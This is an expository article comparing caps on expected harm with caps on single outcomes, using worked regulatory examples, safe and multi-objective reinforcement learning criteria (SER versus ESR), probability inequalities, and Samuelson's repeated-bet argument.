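# Risk limits on expected harm and on single outcomes

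## What is the difference between capping expected harm and capping single outcomes?

A risk limit is a rule about how much harm an activity may cause. Regulators write such limits for industrial plants, and engineers build them into the software that steers robots. Some limits apply to the average harm over many years or runs, so enough good years can make up for a bad one. Others apply to each year or run separately, regardless of the average. The two kinds of limit are nearly equivalent for an activity that does the same harm every time. When the harm is uncertain, one kind may permit an activity that the other forbids.

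A *trial* is one run of the activity the limit applies to, such as a year of operating a plant or a single flight. The *outcome* of a trial, written X, is the harm that results from it, measured in a stated unit such as injuries or tonnes of spilled oil. Nobody knows X beforehand, but an analyst can at best estimate its *probability distribution*, which lists the possible outcomes and the probability of each. The *expected value* of X, written E[X], is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a machine has a 90% chance of injuring nobody in a run and a 10% chance of injuring 50 people, its expected harm is 5 injuries per run, although no run ever injures exactly 5 people.

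A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It may be as simple as "shut the valve when the pressure passes 8 bar", or take account of everything the operator knows. The choice of policy determines the probability distribution of X, so in practice a limit on harm is a test that some policies pass and others fail. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, and *disutility* a number for how bad. Disutility is linear if doubling the harm always doubles the badness, but often it doesn't. For example, 200 casualties may be far more than twice as bad as 100 for a town whose hospital has 150 beds.

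The limits discussed here are binding, so no amount of benefit justifies exceeding them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes constraints in this sense. A policy that fails any constraint ranks below every policy that meets them all, however well the failing policy does on everything else.

### Three forms of cap

An *expected-harm cap* limits the average:

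E[X] ≤ m

Here m is the largest permitted average harm per trial. The rule says nothing about how the harm spreads over trials.

A *single-outcome cap* limits what one trial may do, and it comes in a strict and a lenient version. The strict version is the *sure cap*, under which the harm must never exceed a level c:

P(X ≤ c) = 1

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a cap on every single outcome as an "almost surely" constraint, meaning one that holds with probability 1, and contrasts it with a constraint on the expectation. Such a cap is easy to understand but often impossible to meet. For example, a refinery operator cannot reduce the probability of a large fire to exactly zero without closing the refinery.

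The lenient version, the *chance cap*, therefore tolerates a small probability δ of going over:

P(X > c) ≤ δ

When δ is zero, the chance constraint reduces to the sure cap. The idea comes from operations research, where Charnes and Cooper introduced it for planning under uncertainty in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). Their follow-up, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), describes the method as permitting constraint violations up to specified probability limits.

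Research on safe reinforcement learning has adopted both kinds of limit. Reinforcement learning trains software agents with numerical rewards, and the "safe" branch adds a running total of costs that the agent must keep low. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides limits on the total cost of a run into limits on its expected value and limits on the probability that it exceeds a threshold. One of its examples is an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before reaching the next charging station. A single-outcome cap is the natural choice here, because a driver can be stranded on one trip even if the average trip is within the battery's capacity.

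### Four options under two caps

Suppose a regulator must decide which of four ways of running a facility to allow. A trial is one year of operation. The regulator is considering an expected-harm cap of 10 units a year and a chance cap, which would limit the probability of more than 10 units of harm in a year to 0.1%.

Option A causes 8 units of harm every year. Option B usually causes none, but each year it has a 1% probability of an accident that does 500 units of harm. Option C causes 11 units every year. Option D also usually causes none, but each year it has a 0.05% probability of an accident that does 100,000 units of harm.

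| Option | Harm in one year | Expected harm E[X] | Probability of harm above 10 | Expected-harm cap (10) | Chance cap (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, always | 8 | 0 | passes | passes |
| B | 500 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | 5 | 1% | passes | fails |
| C | 11, always | 11 | 100% | fails | fails |
| D | 100,000 with probability 0.05%, otherwise 0 | 50 | 0.05% | fails | passes |

Meeting one cap does not guarantee meeting the other. Option B's accidents are small enough that its expected harm is only 5, the lowest of the four, but they are so frequent that it exceeds the chance cap tenfold. Option D has by far the highest expected harm, but it meets the chance cap because its accident is rare enough. It would still meet that cap if the accident did a hundred million units of harm, so the chance cap puts no limit on expected harm.

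Option C exceeds each cap by one unit, so it fails both, even though many people would rather live next to it than next to D.

Every option that meets a sure cap of 10 also meets an expected-harm cap of 10, because if harm never exceeds 10, its average cannot either. Of the four options, only A meets the sure cap. A chance cap with δ above zero does not guarantee a limit on expected harm, because it leaves the harm that occurs with probability δ unrestricted. Meeting an expected-harm cap does not guarantee meeting a sure cap, since an average of 5 can include an occasional harm of 500, as B shows.

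Two policies can have the same average damage but very different outcomes in single trials, or episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) includes a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between "left", which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and "right", which brings neither and ends the episode. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly 5 units of damage. If only *expected* damage is capped at 5, the optimal policy that the paper studies goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Average reward and average damage are both still 5, so this policy satisfies the cap. But one episode in six does no damage, and about one in three does more than 5, since the probability of going left six times in a row is (5/6)⁶, or about 0.33.

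### Averaging first or judging first

The two caps differ partly in the order of two steps: averaging over the possible outcomes and judging how bad an outcome is. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which deals with agents that pursue several goals at once, has names for the two orders. Such an agent collects a separate total, or *return*, for each goal, and a utility function then *scalarises* the returns, or combines them into a single number.

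*Scalarised expected returns* (SER) is the utility of the average outcome, u(E[X]). *Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) is the average of the outcomes' utilities, E[u(X)]. If u is linear, the two are equal, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that nonlinear utility, unlike linear utility, does not commute with the expectation.

Averaging first is the older practice, for which *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1982. The explicit contrast goes back to the survey by Roijers and colleagues, which described SER as the standard formulation and reported no known work on multi-objective decision processes that used ESR. In the survey's example, one action gives a reward of (3, 0) or (0, 3), each with probability one half, where the numbers are the amounts of two different goods. The other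 action always gives (1, 1). The utility function multiplies the two amounts, so having plenty of one good and none of the other is worth nothing. Averaging first, as SER does, gives the gamble an average reward of (1.5, 1.5) and a utility of 2.25, so it ranks above the safe action, which has a utility of 1. Judging each outcome first, as ESR does, gives the gamble a utility of 0, so the safe action ranks higher. (In the full version, rewards continue over time, which rescales the figures but changes neither ranking.) *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, a 2018 workshop paper by Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, then offered what was, to their knowledge, the first method for finding good policies under ESR in multi-objective decision processes.

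Whether ESR rewards or punishes a gamble depends on the shape of the utility function, so it is not inherently the cautious criterion. In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) compare two lotteries using a utility function that adds the squares of the two amounts. One lottery pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and the other pays (1, 3) with 90% probability and (10, 2) with 10%. The first, steadier lottery scores higher under SER (18 to 12.02), but the second scores higher under ESR (19.4 to 19). Squaring makes the rare 10 very valuable, and ESR captures this because it applies the utility function to each outcome before averaging, while SER averages the outcomes first.

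The standard example of this choice is a commuter. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives a version in which a commuter with a flexible employer can be late on some days because early days make up for them, and so should plan by SER. If the employer is strict and fines each late arrival, every journey counts and the commuter should plan by ESR.

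The commuter example is usually paired with that of a patient who undergoes a treatment once. This patient's utility comes from one outcome, so the treatment's average effect across a hospital matters little to them. The survey by Roijers and colleagues describes how badly it can go wrong here to average outcomes before applying the utility function. A doctor might give one patient the strongest drug, with full relief and severe side effects, and the next patient a drug with hardly any of either. The averages over patients may look excellent even though each patient has reason to complain.

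SER is appropriate when a person's utility comes from the average over many runs, and ESR when it comes from the single run. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé use the commuter again to show that repetition alone does not determine which applies. A journey that is quick on some days and miserable on others can have an acceptable average and still be a bad way to get to work.

### What counts as one trial

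Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues apply the distinction to a power plant under pollution rules. They recommend SER if the rules limit emissions over a whole year, which lets the plant pollute more on some days than on others, and ESR if the plant pays a fine for every day above a certain level.

The example is looser than the definitions because a yearly limit applies to the plant's actual emissions, not its expected emissions. The yearly limit is in effect a cap on an average if a trial lasts a day, but a cap on a single outcome if a trial lasts a year. So a cap has no definite meaning unless it specifies how long a trial lasts. Option D passes a chance cap of 0.1% per year but would fail a chance cap of 0.1% per decade, because the probability of the large accident over ten years of operation is about 0.5%.

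Mertens and colleagues add a still shorter unit for judging harm, the single time step. In a car collision, injury rises faster than the force of the impact, so many light bumps do not add up to the harm of one hard crash. Harm therefore has to be judged at each impact, before it is added up. They argue that one decision problem can contain harms on several of these timescales, as when a toxic substance is dangerous both in one large dose and in small doses over months.

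### The two thresholds in a chance cap

SER and ESR were developed for problems with several goals, while the options above have only one measure of harm. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, note that the two coincide in ordinary single-goal reinforcement learning, which has no utility function. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for adding one. If that function is nonlinear, it matters whether it is applied before or after averaging, even for a single quantity. For example, if disutility is the square of the harm, averaging before squaring gives 8² = 64 for Option A and 5² = 25 for Option B, so B looks better. Squaring before averaging still gives 64 for A, but gives 1% of 500², or 2,500, for B, so A looks better.

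The expected-harm cap follows the SER order, averaging the harm before comparing it with m. The sure cap follows the ESR order. It compares each outcome with c first and is met only if every outcome is within c.

A chance cap does some of each. Write 1[X > c] for a quantity that equals 1 if the harm of a trial exceeds c and 0 if it does not. The average of this quantity is the probability of exceeding c, so the chance cap can also take the form

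E[1[X > c]] ≤ δ

The harm level c is applied to each outcome before averaging, to classify it as acceptable or unacceptable. The permitted probability δ is applied to the average, to limit how often unacceptable outcomes may occur. A chance cap is therefore an expected-harm cap in which harm is 1 for an unacceptable outcome and 0 for an acceptable one. When a trial has many steps, this equivalence depends on what is counted. A run that enters a danger zone ten times adds ten to the count of violations but only one to the number of runs that went wrong, so a limit on the expected count is stricter than the same limit on the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that, with a suitable choice of cost, a cap on expected cost can guarantee a probabilistic cap, but that the two formulations are still not equivalent.

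Ding and colleagues use a test problem that has only the outer threshold. A trader flies to another planet and back, and the goal is to take as little time as possible with at least an 88% probability of a safe return. Each voyage either succeeds or fails, so the threshold makes sense only for the average over voyages, and Ding and colleagues therefore treat the problem as one of SER. A policy with a 90% success rate and an average time of 14.5 qualifies, but a policy with an average time of 8.5 does not, because it succeeds only 85% of the time.

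Tightening each threshold in the regulator's chance cap would rule out a different option. Lowering c from 10 to 5 would rule out Option A, which causes 8 units of harm every year, but would still allow D. Lowering δ from 0.1% to 0.01% would rule out D but not A.

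## When do the two caps disagree, and by how much?

Options A and C each cause a constant amount of harm from year to year, and each either passes both caps or fails both. Options B and D, whose harm varies from year to year, pass one cap and fail the other. The size of the disagreement depends on how much the harm varies and on the shape of the function that turns harm into badness.

### Jensen's inequality

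A function g is *convex* if its graph curves upwards, as the graph of x² does. For any convex function and any uncertain harm X,

E[g(X)] ≥ g(E[X])

This is Jensen's inequality, and its proof needs only one straight line. Write μ for the mean E[X] and draw the tangent to the graph of g at μ. A convex graph never dips below its tangent, so for every possible harm x

g(x) ≥ g(μ) + s(x − μ)

where s is the slope of the tangent. Now average both sides over the possible outcomes. The left side becomes E[g(X)]. On the right, X − μ averages to zero because μ is the average of X, so only g(μ) remains. For a *concave* function, whose graph curves downwards, the inequality reverses.

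If disutility is the square of the harm, the gap between the two sides has a simple exact value. The *variance* of X is the average squared distance from the mean, E[(X − μ)²]. Multiplying out the square gives E[X²] − μ², and therefore

E[X²] = (E[X])² + variance

| Option | Square of the mean | Variance | Mean of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| B | 25 | 2,475 | 2,500 |
| C | 121 | 0 | 121 |
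| D | 2,500 | 4,997,500 | 5,000,000 |

Option B ranks first of the four if the regulator averages before squaring, but third if the regulator squares first, behind even Option C, which fails both caps. The gap between the two results has no upper limit, because an accident of size h with probability 5/h always has an expected harm of 5, while its average square is 5h. That average square is 2,500 for an accident of 500 units and 5 million for an accident of a million units.

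A limit based on an increasing convex function, such as the square, is stricter than the matching cap on expected harm. Suppose the regulator limits average squared harm to 100, the figure for a facility that causes exactly 10 units every year. Any facility that meets this limit has an expected harm of at most 10, because the square of the mean cannot exceed the mean of the squares. B meets the expected-harm cap but exceeds the squared-harm limit. With an increasing concave function, such as the square root, the expected-harm cap is stricter. Every facility with an expected harm of at most 10 has an average square root of at most √10, or about 3.16. D also meets this square-root limit, with an average of only about 0.16, but its expected harm exceeds 10.

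### A threshold is neither convex nor concave

The indicator in the regulator's chance cap is 0 for harm up to 10 and 1 for harm above 10, so its graph is a step. A convex graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, and a concave graph never falls below one. The step rises above such lines in some places and falls below them in others, so it is neither convex nor concave.

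For Option B, the straight line between the step's values at harm 0 and harm 500 has a height of 0.01 at B's mean of 5, where the step is still at 0. For Option D, the line from harm 0 to harm 100,000 has a height of 0.0005 at D's mean of 50, where the step is already at 1. The line's height is the probability of harm above 10, which the chance cap limits, and the step's height is the result of judging the mean instead. Judging each outcome is therefore harsher on B and more lenient on D than judging the mean. Which cap is stricter depends on whether the mean is above or below the threshold, so Jensen's inequality cannot settle it.

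Smoother thresholds have the same property. Mertens and colleagues use one in a scheduling example with three workers who handle toxic substances, because toxic effects typically rise slowly at low doses, then steeply, then level off. Their curve for a worker's total dose over a month has its midpoint at 400 units. On a damage scale from 0 to 1, a worker who is certain to receive 300 units suffers damage of 0.12. A worker with equal chances of receiving 200 and 400 has the same expected dose but an expected damage of 0.26. Above the midpoint, uncertainty lowers expected damage, from 0.88 for a worker certain to receive 500 units to 0.74 for one with equal chances of 400 and 600. An employer who minimises expected damage on such a curve may therefore have a reason to choose uncertain doses for the workers who are already the most exposed.

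### Both caps limit an average

Since the chance cap limits the average of an indicator, both caps have the form

E[g(X)] ≤ k

For the expected-harm cap, g(x) = x and k = m. For the chance cap, g(x) is 1 when x is above c and 0 otherwise, and k = δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses this shared form to handle both kinds of constraint with one training method.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) counts each failed run only once by modeling failure as passing through a special state that no run can enter twice. The total undiscounted cost of a run is then either 0 or 1. The paper proves that its limit on expected cost is equivalent to a version of its chance constraint that gives early time steps more weight.

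Both caps limit a quantity of the form E[g(X)], so if an operator chooses at random between two policies, the resulting value is the weighted average of the values for the two. Option B fails the chance cap on its own. But if the operator draws lots each year and runs B with probability 10% and A otherwise, the probability of more than 10 units of harm is 0.1%, which is just within the cap. Likewise, running D with probability 4% and A otherwise has an expected harm of 9.68, which meets the expected-harm cap. To prevent this, a regulator has to apply the cap after the draw, to the option the operator will actually run.

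### What one cap guarantees about the other

Harm is never negative, and this alone is enough to link the mean to the probability of a large harm. Markov's inequality states that for any positive c,

P(X ≥ c) ≤ E[X]/c

This follows from comparing X/c with an indicator that equals 1 if X is at least c and 0 otherwise. X/c is at least 1 in the first case and at least 0 in the second, so the indicator never exceeds it. The indicator's average therefore cannot exceed the average of X/c.

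In the regulator's chance cap, c is 10 and δ is 0.1%, so a facility is guaranteed to pass if its expected harm is at most 0.1% of 10, or 0.01. That is a thousandth of the expected-harm cap. Many facilities with much higher expected harm also pass, including A, whose mean is 8. But no appreciably higher limit on the mean alone would guarantee a pass, because a facility with a slightly more than 0.1% chance of an accident causing slightly more than 10 units of harm fails with a mean barely above 0.01.

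An expected-harm cap of 10 restricts only very large single outcomes, by limiting their probability. By Markov's inequality, the probability of 100 units or more is at most 10%, and the probability of 10,000 units or more is at most 0.1%. Option B shows that these limits can be reached. Its mean harm is 5, so its probability of causing 500 units or more can be at most 1%, and it is exactly 1%.

A limit on the average square of harm gives more protection against large accidents than a limit on expected harm. Applying Markov's inequality to X² gives P(X ≥ c) ≤ E[X²]/c², so if the average square is at most 100, the probability of at least 1,000 units of harm is at most 0.01%. An expected-harm cap of 10 only guarantees that this probability is at most 1%, even though a facility that causes exactly 10 units every year just meets both limits.

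Engineers use inequalities of this kind to make chance caps easier to compute with. As *Chance Constraint Robust Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2020) notes, such a cap is generally non-convex, which makes it hard to find the best design that meets it. A common remedy is to replace the step with a convex function that lies on or above it everywhere. Every design that meets the new limit also meets the chance cap, but the new limit rejects some acceptable designs. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) lists replacements named after Markov, Chebyshev and Chernoff, of which Markov's is the least conservative. It is a ramp that stays at zero up to some level below c, reaches 1 at c and keeps rising at the same slope. According to *Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions* (2015), no increasing convex function fits the step more closely,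 apart from a choice of scale.

That scale determines where the ramp starts. A ramp that starts at 0 gives Markov's inequality, and Option A fails, scoring 0.8 against a limit of 0.001. If the ramp starts at 8, Option A scores 0 and passes. Option D passes the original chance cap but fails the replacement wherever the ramp starts, because the ramp keeps rising with the size of the accident. D scores about 25 when the ramp starts at 8. Choosing the best starting point turns the limit into a limit on CVaR, the average harm in the worst fraction of trials. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) calls this approximation "often quite conservative in practice" and describes an S-shaped alternative that often gives much less conservative solutions.

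In the other direction, a chance cap limits the mean only if harm has a maximum, M. With probability at least 1 − δ the harm is at most c, and in the remaining trials it is at most M. Therefore

E[X] ≤ (1 − δ)c + δM

If no accident can exceed 100,000 units, the regulator's chance cap keeps expected harm to at most about 110. To guarantee an expected harm of at most 10, the regulator would have to lower c. Lowering c to 5 and keeping δ at 0.1% guarantees this for any facility whose worst possible accident is at most 5,005 units. Sometimes a physical limit sets the maximum. For example, a tank that holds 5,000 tonnes of oil cannot spill more than that.

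Both bounds help explain a gap that *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) describes. The agent should stay safe throughout a run with high probability. To make learning easier, the paper replaces this with a requirement on safety averaged over time steps, which it notes is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose each run has 100 steps and at most 1% of runs may fail. If at least 99% of runs are entirely safe, the average number of unsafe steps per run is at most 1, because a failed run has at most 100. But the average is also 1 if every run has one unsafe step. By Markov's inequality, the average would have to be at most 0.01 to guarantee that 99% of runs are safe. The paper tightens the averaged requirement by a suitable margin, which preserves the original guarantee up to a chosen time horizon.

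### When the order makes no difference

SER and ESR agree if utility is linear. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal-form games*, prove this for games in which each player has several goals. Utility only has to be linear over the outcomes that can occur, so a surcharge on spills above 1,000 tonnes makes no difference for a ship that carries 300 tonnes. The two criteria also agree if nothing is random, because the mean is then the outcome itself.

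Linear utility does not reconcile the two caps, because the chance cap's indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at c under any utility function. If harm is certain, the caps agree when m equals c. They can also agree if an accident always causes the same known harm h, above c, and there is otherwise no harm. The mean is then h times the probability of an accident, so a chance cap of δ is equivalent to an expected-harm cap of δh. For accidents of 500 units, as in B, the regulator's chance cap is equivalent to a mean of at most 0.5. The regulator's expected-harm cap of 10 is more lenient than that, so it allows B, which has a mean of 5, although the chance cap rules B out. For accidents of 100,000 units, as in D, the chance cap is equivalent to a mean of at most 100. The expected-harm cap is now the stricter one, and it rules out D, which has a mean of 50 and meets the chance cap.

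With only one kind of harm, applying an increasing nonlinear function *after* averaging doesn't change the rankings. An option with a lower mean also has a lower square of the mean, and a limit of 100 on that square is the same as a limit of 10 on the mean. The nonlinearity in SER therefore affects rankings only when there are several objectives to combine. Applying a nonlinear function *before* averaging can reorder options even for a single harm, as squaring did with A and B.

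The utility function does not have to be increasing. Vamplew and colleagues discuss an agent that should gather enough of a resource and then stop. Making utility rise more slowly above the target would not stop it, because more would still be better. They therefore propose a utility function that falls with distance from the target in either direction. Suppose the target is 10 and a policy gathers either 0 or 20, with equal probability. Under SER this policy is perfect because its mean is 10, but under ESR it scores poorly because it misses the target by 10 every time.

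### Several objectives

Suppose a workshop makes left and right shoes, and only complete pairs are worth anything. With x left shoes and y right shoes, utility is the number of pairs, min(x, y). Each day a coin toss decides whether the workshop makes (10, 0) or (0, 10). The average output is (5, 5), so SER gives a utility of 5, but ESR gives 0 because no single day produces a pair. SER is the right criterion if the workshop can store shoes until it can pair them. If it has to sell or discard each day's output, it never earns anything, and even making (1, 1) every day would be better.

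The same calculation applies to harm that falls on different people. Suppose a rule limits the harm to the worse-affected of two towns to 6 units, and under a proposed plan a coin toss decides which town suffers 10 units and which suffers none. Each town's expected harm is 5 units, so the plan passes if the regulator averages over the coin toss before applying the limit. If the regulator applies the limit to each outcome instead, the plan fails, because one town suffers 10 units however the coin lands.

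With several objectives, SER can also reward randomness itself. *AETDICE* gives an example in which utility is the sum of the logarithms of two returns. Under SER, the best policy tosses a coin between two lopsided actions and scores log 25, while a balanced action scores log 16. Under ESR, the coin toss scores only log 9, so the balanced action is better. A coin toss between two policies can never beat the better one under ESR, because its value is the average of theirs.

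In games, the choice of criterion can determine whether there is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Rădulescu and colleagues show that under ESR every finite game of the kind they study has one, but that under SER there may be none. In their example, two players jointly determine a pair of amounts that always add up to 4. One player's utility is the sum of the squares, which is highest when the amounts are unequal, and the other's is the product, which is highest when they are equal.

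Under ESR, the players can settle on a coin toss between (3, 1) and (1, 3), which gives the first player a utility of 10 and the second a utility of 3. Under SER, the coin toss is valued at its average, (2, 2), which is worth 8 to the first player, who would do better by always producing (3, 1), worth 10. The second player would then want to move the average back to (2, 2), and the first would want to move it away again.

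### Comparisons that need no criterion

Sometimes one policy is at least as good as another under both caps. A policy has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if its probability of exceeding z is no higher for every harm level z, and lower for at least one. The dominant policy is at least as good on any chance cap, because c is one of the levels z. Its expected harm is also no higher, because the mean of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve of P(X > z). Hayes and colleagues set out the proof for rewards, where more is better, and also prove that the dominant policy has at least as high an expected utility for every increasing utility function. Someone who accepts that less harm is better can therefore choose the dominant policy without deciding how much worse 200 casualties are than 100.

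Halving the probability of B's accident, or reducing its size from 500 units to 300, gives a policy that dominates B. Neither change can turn a pass into a fail under either cap. But the new policy may still fail, since dominance only compares it with B. For example, halving the accident's probability to 0.5% would still leave it at five times the chance cap.

A dominates C, but dominance doesn't rank any of the other five pairs among the regulator's four options. For example, B is less likely than A to cause more than 5 units of harm but more likely to cause more than 10. D is less likely than B to cause more than 100 units but more likely to cause more than 1,000. More generally, if each of two policies passes a cap that the other fails, neither can dominate the other.

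With several objectives, dominance guarantees less. For two goods, Hayes and colleagues compare the probabilities that both amounts fall at or below given levels, and the better policy has the lower probability at every pair of levels. Their theorem on expected utility then also requires that having more of one good does not make an extra unit of the other more valuable. Left and right shoes violate this condition because each is worth more with a match. The coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) dominates the one between (10, 10) and (0, 0) because it never leaves the workshop short of both kinds, but it never produces a pair, and the dominated coin toss produces five pairs a day on average.

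## Does repeating a risk make the average the right thing to cap?

Someone who runs Option B for a century can expect about one accident and 99 years without one. One argument for capping expected harm is that good and bad luck even out over enough trials, so only the average matters. This argument works when the trials are numerous and independent, their harms simply add up, and no single accident stops the sequence. The number of trials needed is larger than most people would guess.

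### What the law of large numbers guarantees

Trials are *independent* if the result of one does not change the probabilities in the others. Suppose independent trials have the same distribution and an expected harm of μ. By the law of large numbers, the average harm over n trials is probably close to μ when n is large. For any positive margin ε, the probability that the average differs from μ by ε or more approaches zero as n grows.

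Markov's inequality gives a short proof if the variance is finite. If one trial has variance σ², the average of n independent trials has variance σ²/n. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance between the average and μ gives

P(|average − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(nε²)

For Option B, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 2,475, the probability that the average reaches 10 is therefore at most 99/n. This bound is below 1% after 10,000 years, but after 100 years it is 99%, which rules out almost nothing. The exact probability that the average exceeds 10 over 100 years is about 8%, because that requires at least three accidents.

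| Years of Option B | Probability that the average exceeds 10 | Probability of at least one year above 10 | Expected total harm | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 50 | 157 |
| 49 | 39% | 39% | 245 | 348 |
| 100 | 8% | 63% | 500 | 497 |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 99.996% | 5,000 | 1,573 |

At first, repetition makes a bad average more likely. During the first 49 years, a single accident is enough to push the average above 10, and each further year adds another chance of one. From year 50, it takes two accidents. A facility with a 40-year licence has a 33% chance of finishing with an average above 10, although its expected harm is only 5 a year.

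Meanwhile, the probability of at least one accident in n years, 1 − 0.99ⁿ, rises to 63% over a century and close to certainty over a millennium. The total also becomes harder to predict, as the last column shows. (The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the mean.) The law of large numbers guarantees that the *average* settles down, but not the total, which is what people who live near a plant suffer.

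Risk accumulates in the same way under a chance cap. A facility with an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding 10 units each year just meets the regulator's cap every year, but has a 9.5% chance of exceeding 10 units at least once in a century. Any fixed yearly probability above zero makes exceeding 10 units almost certain eventually. To keep the probability below 0.1% over a century, the regulator could allow only about 0.001% a year. For a facility with no closing date, the yearly allowance would have to keep shrinking, for example by starting at 0.05% and halving every year.

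### Shared causes and final accidents

Suppose a hundred facilities each run Option B with the same control software, and the only cause of accidents is a fault in that software that affects all of them at once. In any given year, either all hundred facilities have an accident or none does. The average harm per facility is 500 with probability 1% and otherwise zero, the same as for a single facility. Adding a thousand more such facilities would increase the total harm when the fault occurs, but would not change its probability or the harm per facility.

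The average has a 1% chance of exceeding 10 here, compared with 8% for a hundred independent facilities. But when it does exceed 10, the total harm is 50,000 units in one year. Independent facilities would have a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of causing that much harm in a year.

Weaker connections also limit the benefit of averaging. If every pair of trials has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

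σ²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.1, no number of facilities averages out better than ten independent ones would. Doubt about the accident probability itself has a similar effect, because an estimate that is too low is too low for every year at once.

The law of large numbers also depends on the trials continuing. If Option B has an accident in its tenth year, its average harm to date is 50, and forty more years without an accident will bring that down to 10. If the accident destroys the facility, the average stays at 50. If B's first accident ends its operation, B has a 39% chance over a century of finishing with an average above 10 for the years it ran, compared with 8% if it keeps running after accidents.

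Bankruptcy and extinction are the extreme cases. A gambler who stakes everything on every round of an even-money bet, with a 60% chance of winning each round, has an expected gain of 20% per round. After ten rounds, the expected fortune is 6.2 times the original one, but there is a 99.4% chance that the gambler is bankrupt and has nothing left to bet. A casino is much safer because its stakes are small compared with its capital. Even so, as the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the management can make the odds favourable and ruin improbable, but can never rule out a run of bad luck that bankrupts the casino.

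### Samuelson's colleague

Samuelson's paper is mainly about a bet he offered some colleagues at lunch. They would win $200 or lose $100 on a coin toss. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. He explained that the law of averages would then make him virtually sure to come out ahead.

He was right about the probability. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and he needs only 34 wins to make money. His chance of losing money is about 0.04%, compared with 50% for a single bet. But the largest possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000. A chance cap that limits the probability of *any* loss to 1% would therefore permit the hundred bets but forbid a single one. A sure cap of $100 on the loss would do the opposite.

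Samuelson thought his colleague had made a mistake. The colleague accepted expected utility theory, on which a person should choose the option with the highest average utility. Samuelson proved that if someone who follows this theory would refuse a bet at every wealth level within some range, then no sequence of independent bets of that kind is worth accepting for them, as long as it keeps their wealth within the range.

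The proof works backwards from the last bet. Whatever the colleague's wealth is after 99 bets, he would rather not make the hundredth, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. The same reasoning shows that he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. In symbols, if Wₖ is his wealth after k bets and u is his utility function, refusal at every wealth level means that

E[u(Wₖ₊₁) | Wₖ] < u(Wₖ)

where the left side is his average utility after one more bet, given what he has now. Averaging over the possible values of Wₖ gives E[u(Wₖ₊₁)] < E[u(Wₖ)]. Expected utility therefore falls with every bet he adds.

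The theorem assumes much more than the colleague said. He refused one bet at his current wealth, but the theorem requires him to refuse it at every level of wealth he could reach before the last toss, from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer. Samuelson acknowledged this in a footnote. If single bets become acceptable at higher incomes, and losses at lower incomes are not infinitely bad, a long sequence may be worth accepting. *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance* (Moher and Koehler, 2010) cites four later papers for the point that the colleague's pair of choices need not conflict with expected utility theory.

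One utility function that produces his choices has a kink at his present wealth, with every dollar below that level counting 2.5 times as much as a dollar above it. A single bet is then worth ½(200) − ½(250) = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets can end in a gain of $400, a gain of $100 or a loss of $200, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. Together they are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so he accepts them. The theorem does not apply because he refuses single bets only within about $33 of his starting wealth. Winning or losing the first toss takes him outside that range, so he would accept the second.

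Refusing the $200 bet at *every* wealth level, by contrast, implies preferences that hardly anyone has. If utility is concave, so that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable as wealth grows, these refusals imply that the value of an extra dollar more than halves with each additional $300 of wealth. An unlimited fortune would then be worth less than 600 times the value of one extra dollar today, so the colleague would have to refuse an even chance of winning any sum, however large, or losing $600. The economist Matthew Rabin made this kind of argument famous. As Ert and Erev (2013) report in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, he observed that if a concave utility function explains why someone refuses an even chance to win $11 or lose $10, that person must also refuse an even chance to win a billion dollars or lose $100.

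Becoming more tolerant of risk with wealth does not by itself justify the colleague's choice either. Whelan (2024) studies this assumption in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*. A standard example is someone with logarithmic utility, who accepts one of the $200 bets if their wealth is above $200 but accepts a package of two only if it is above about $248. If their wealth is between those figures, they accept one bet and refuse two, the opposite of what the colleague did.

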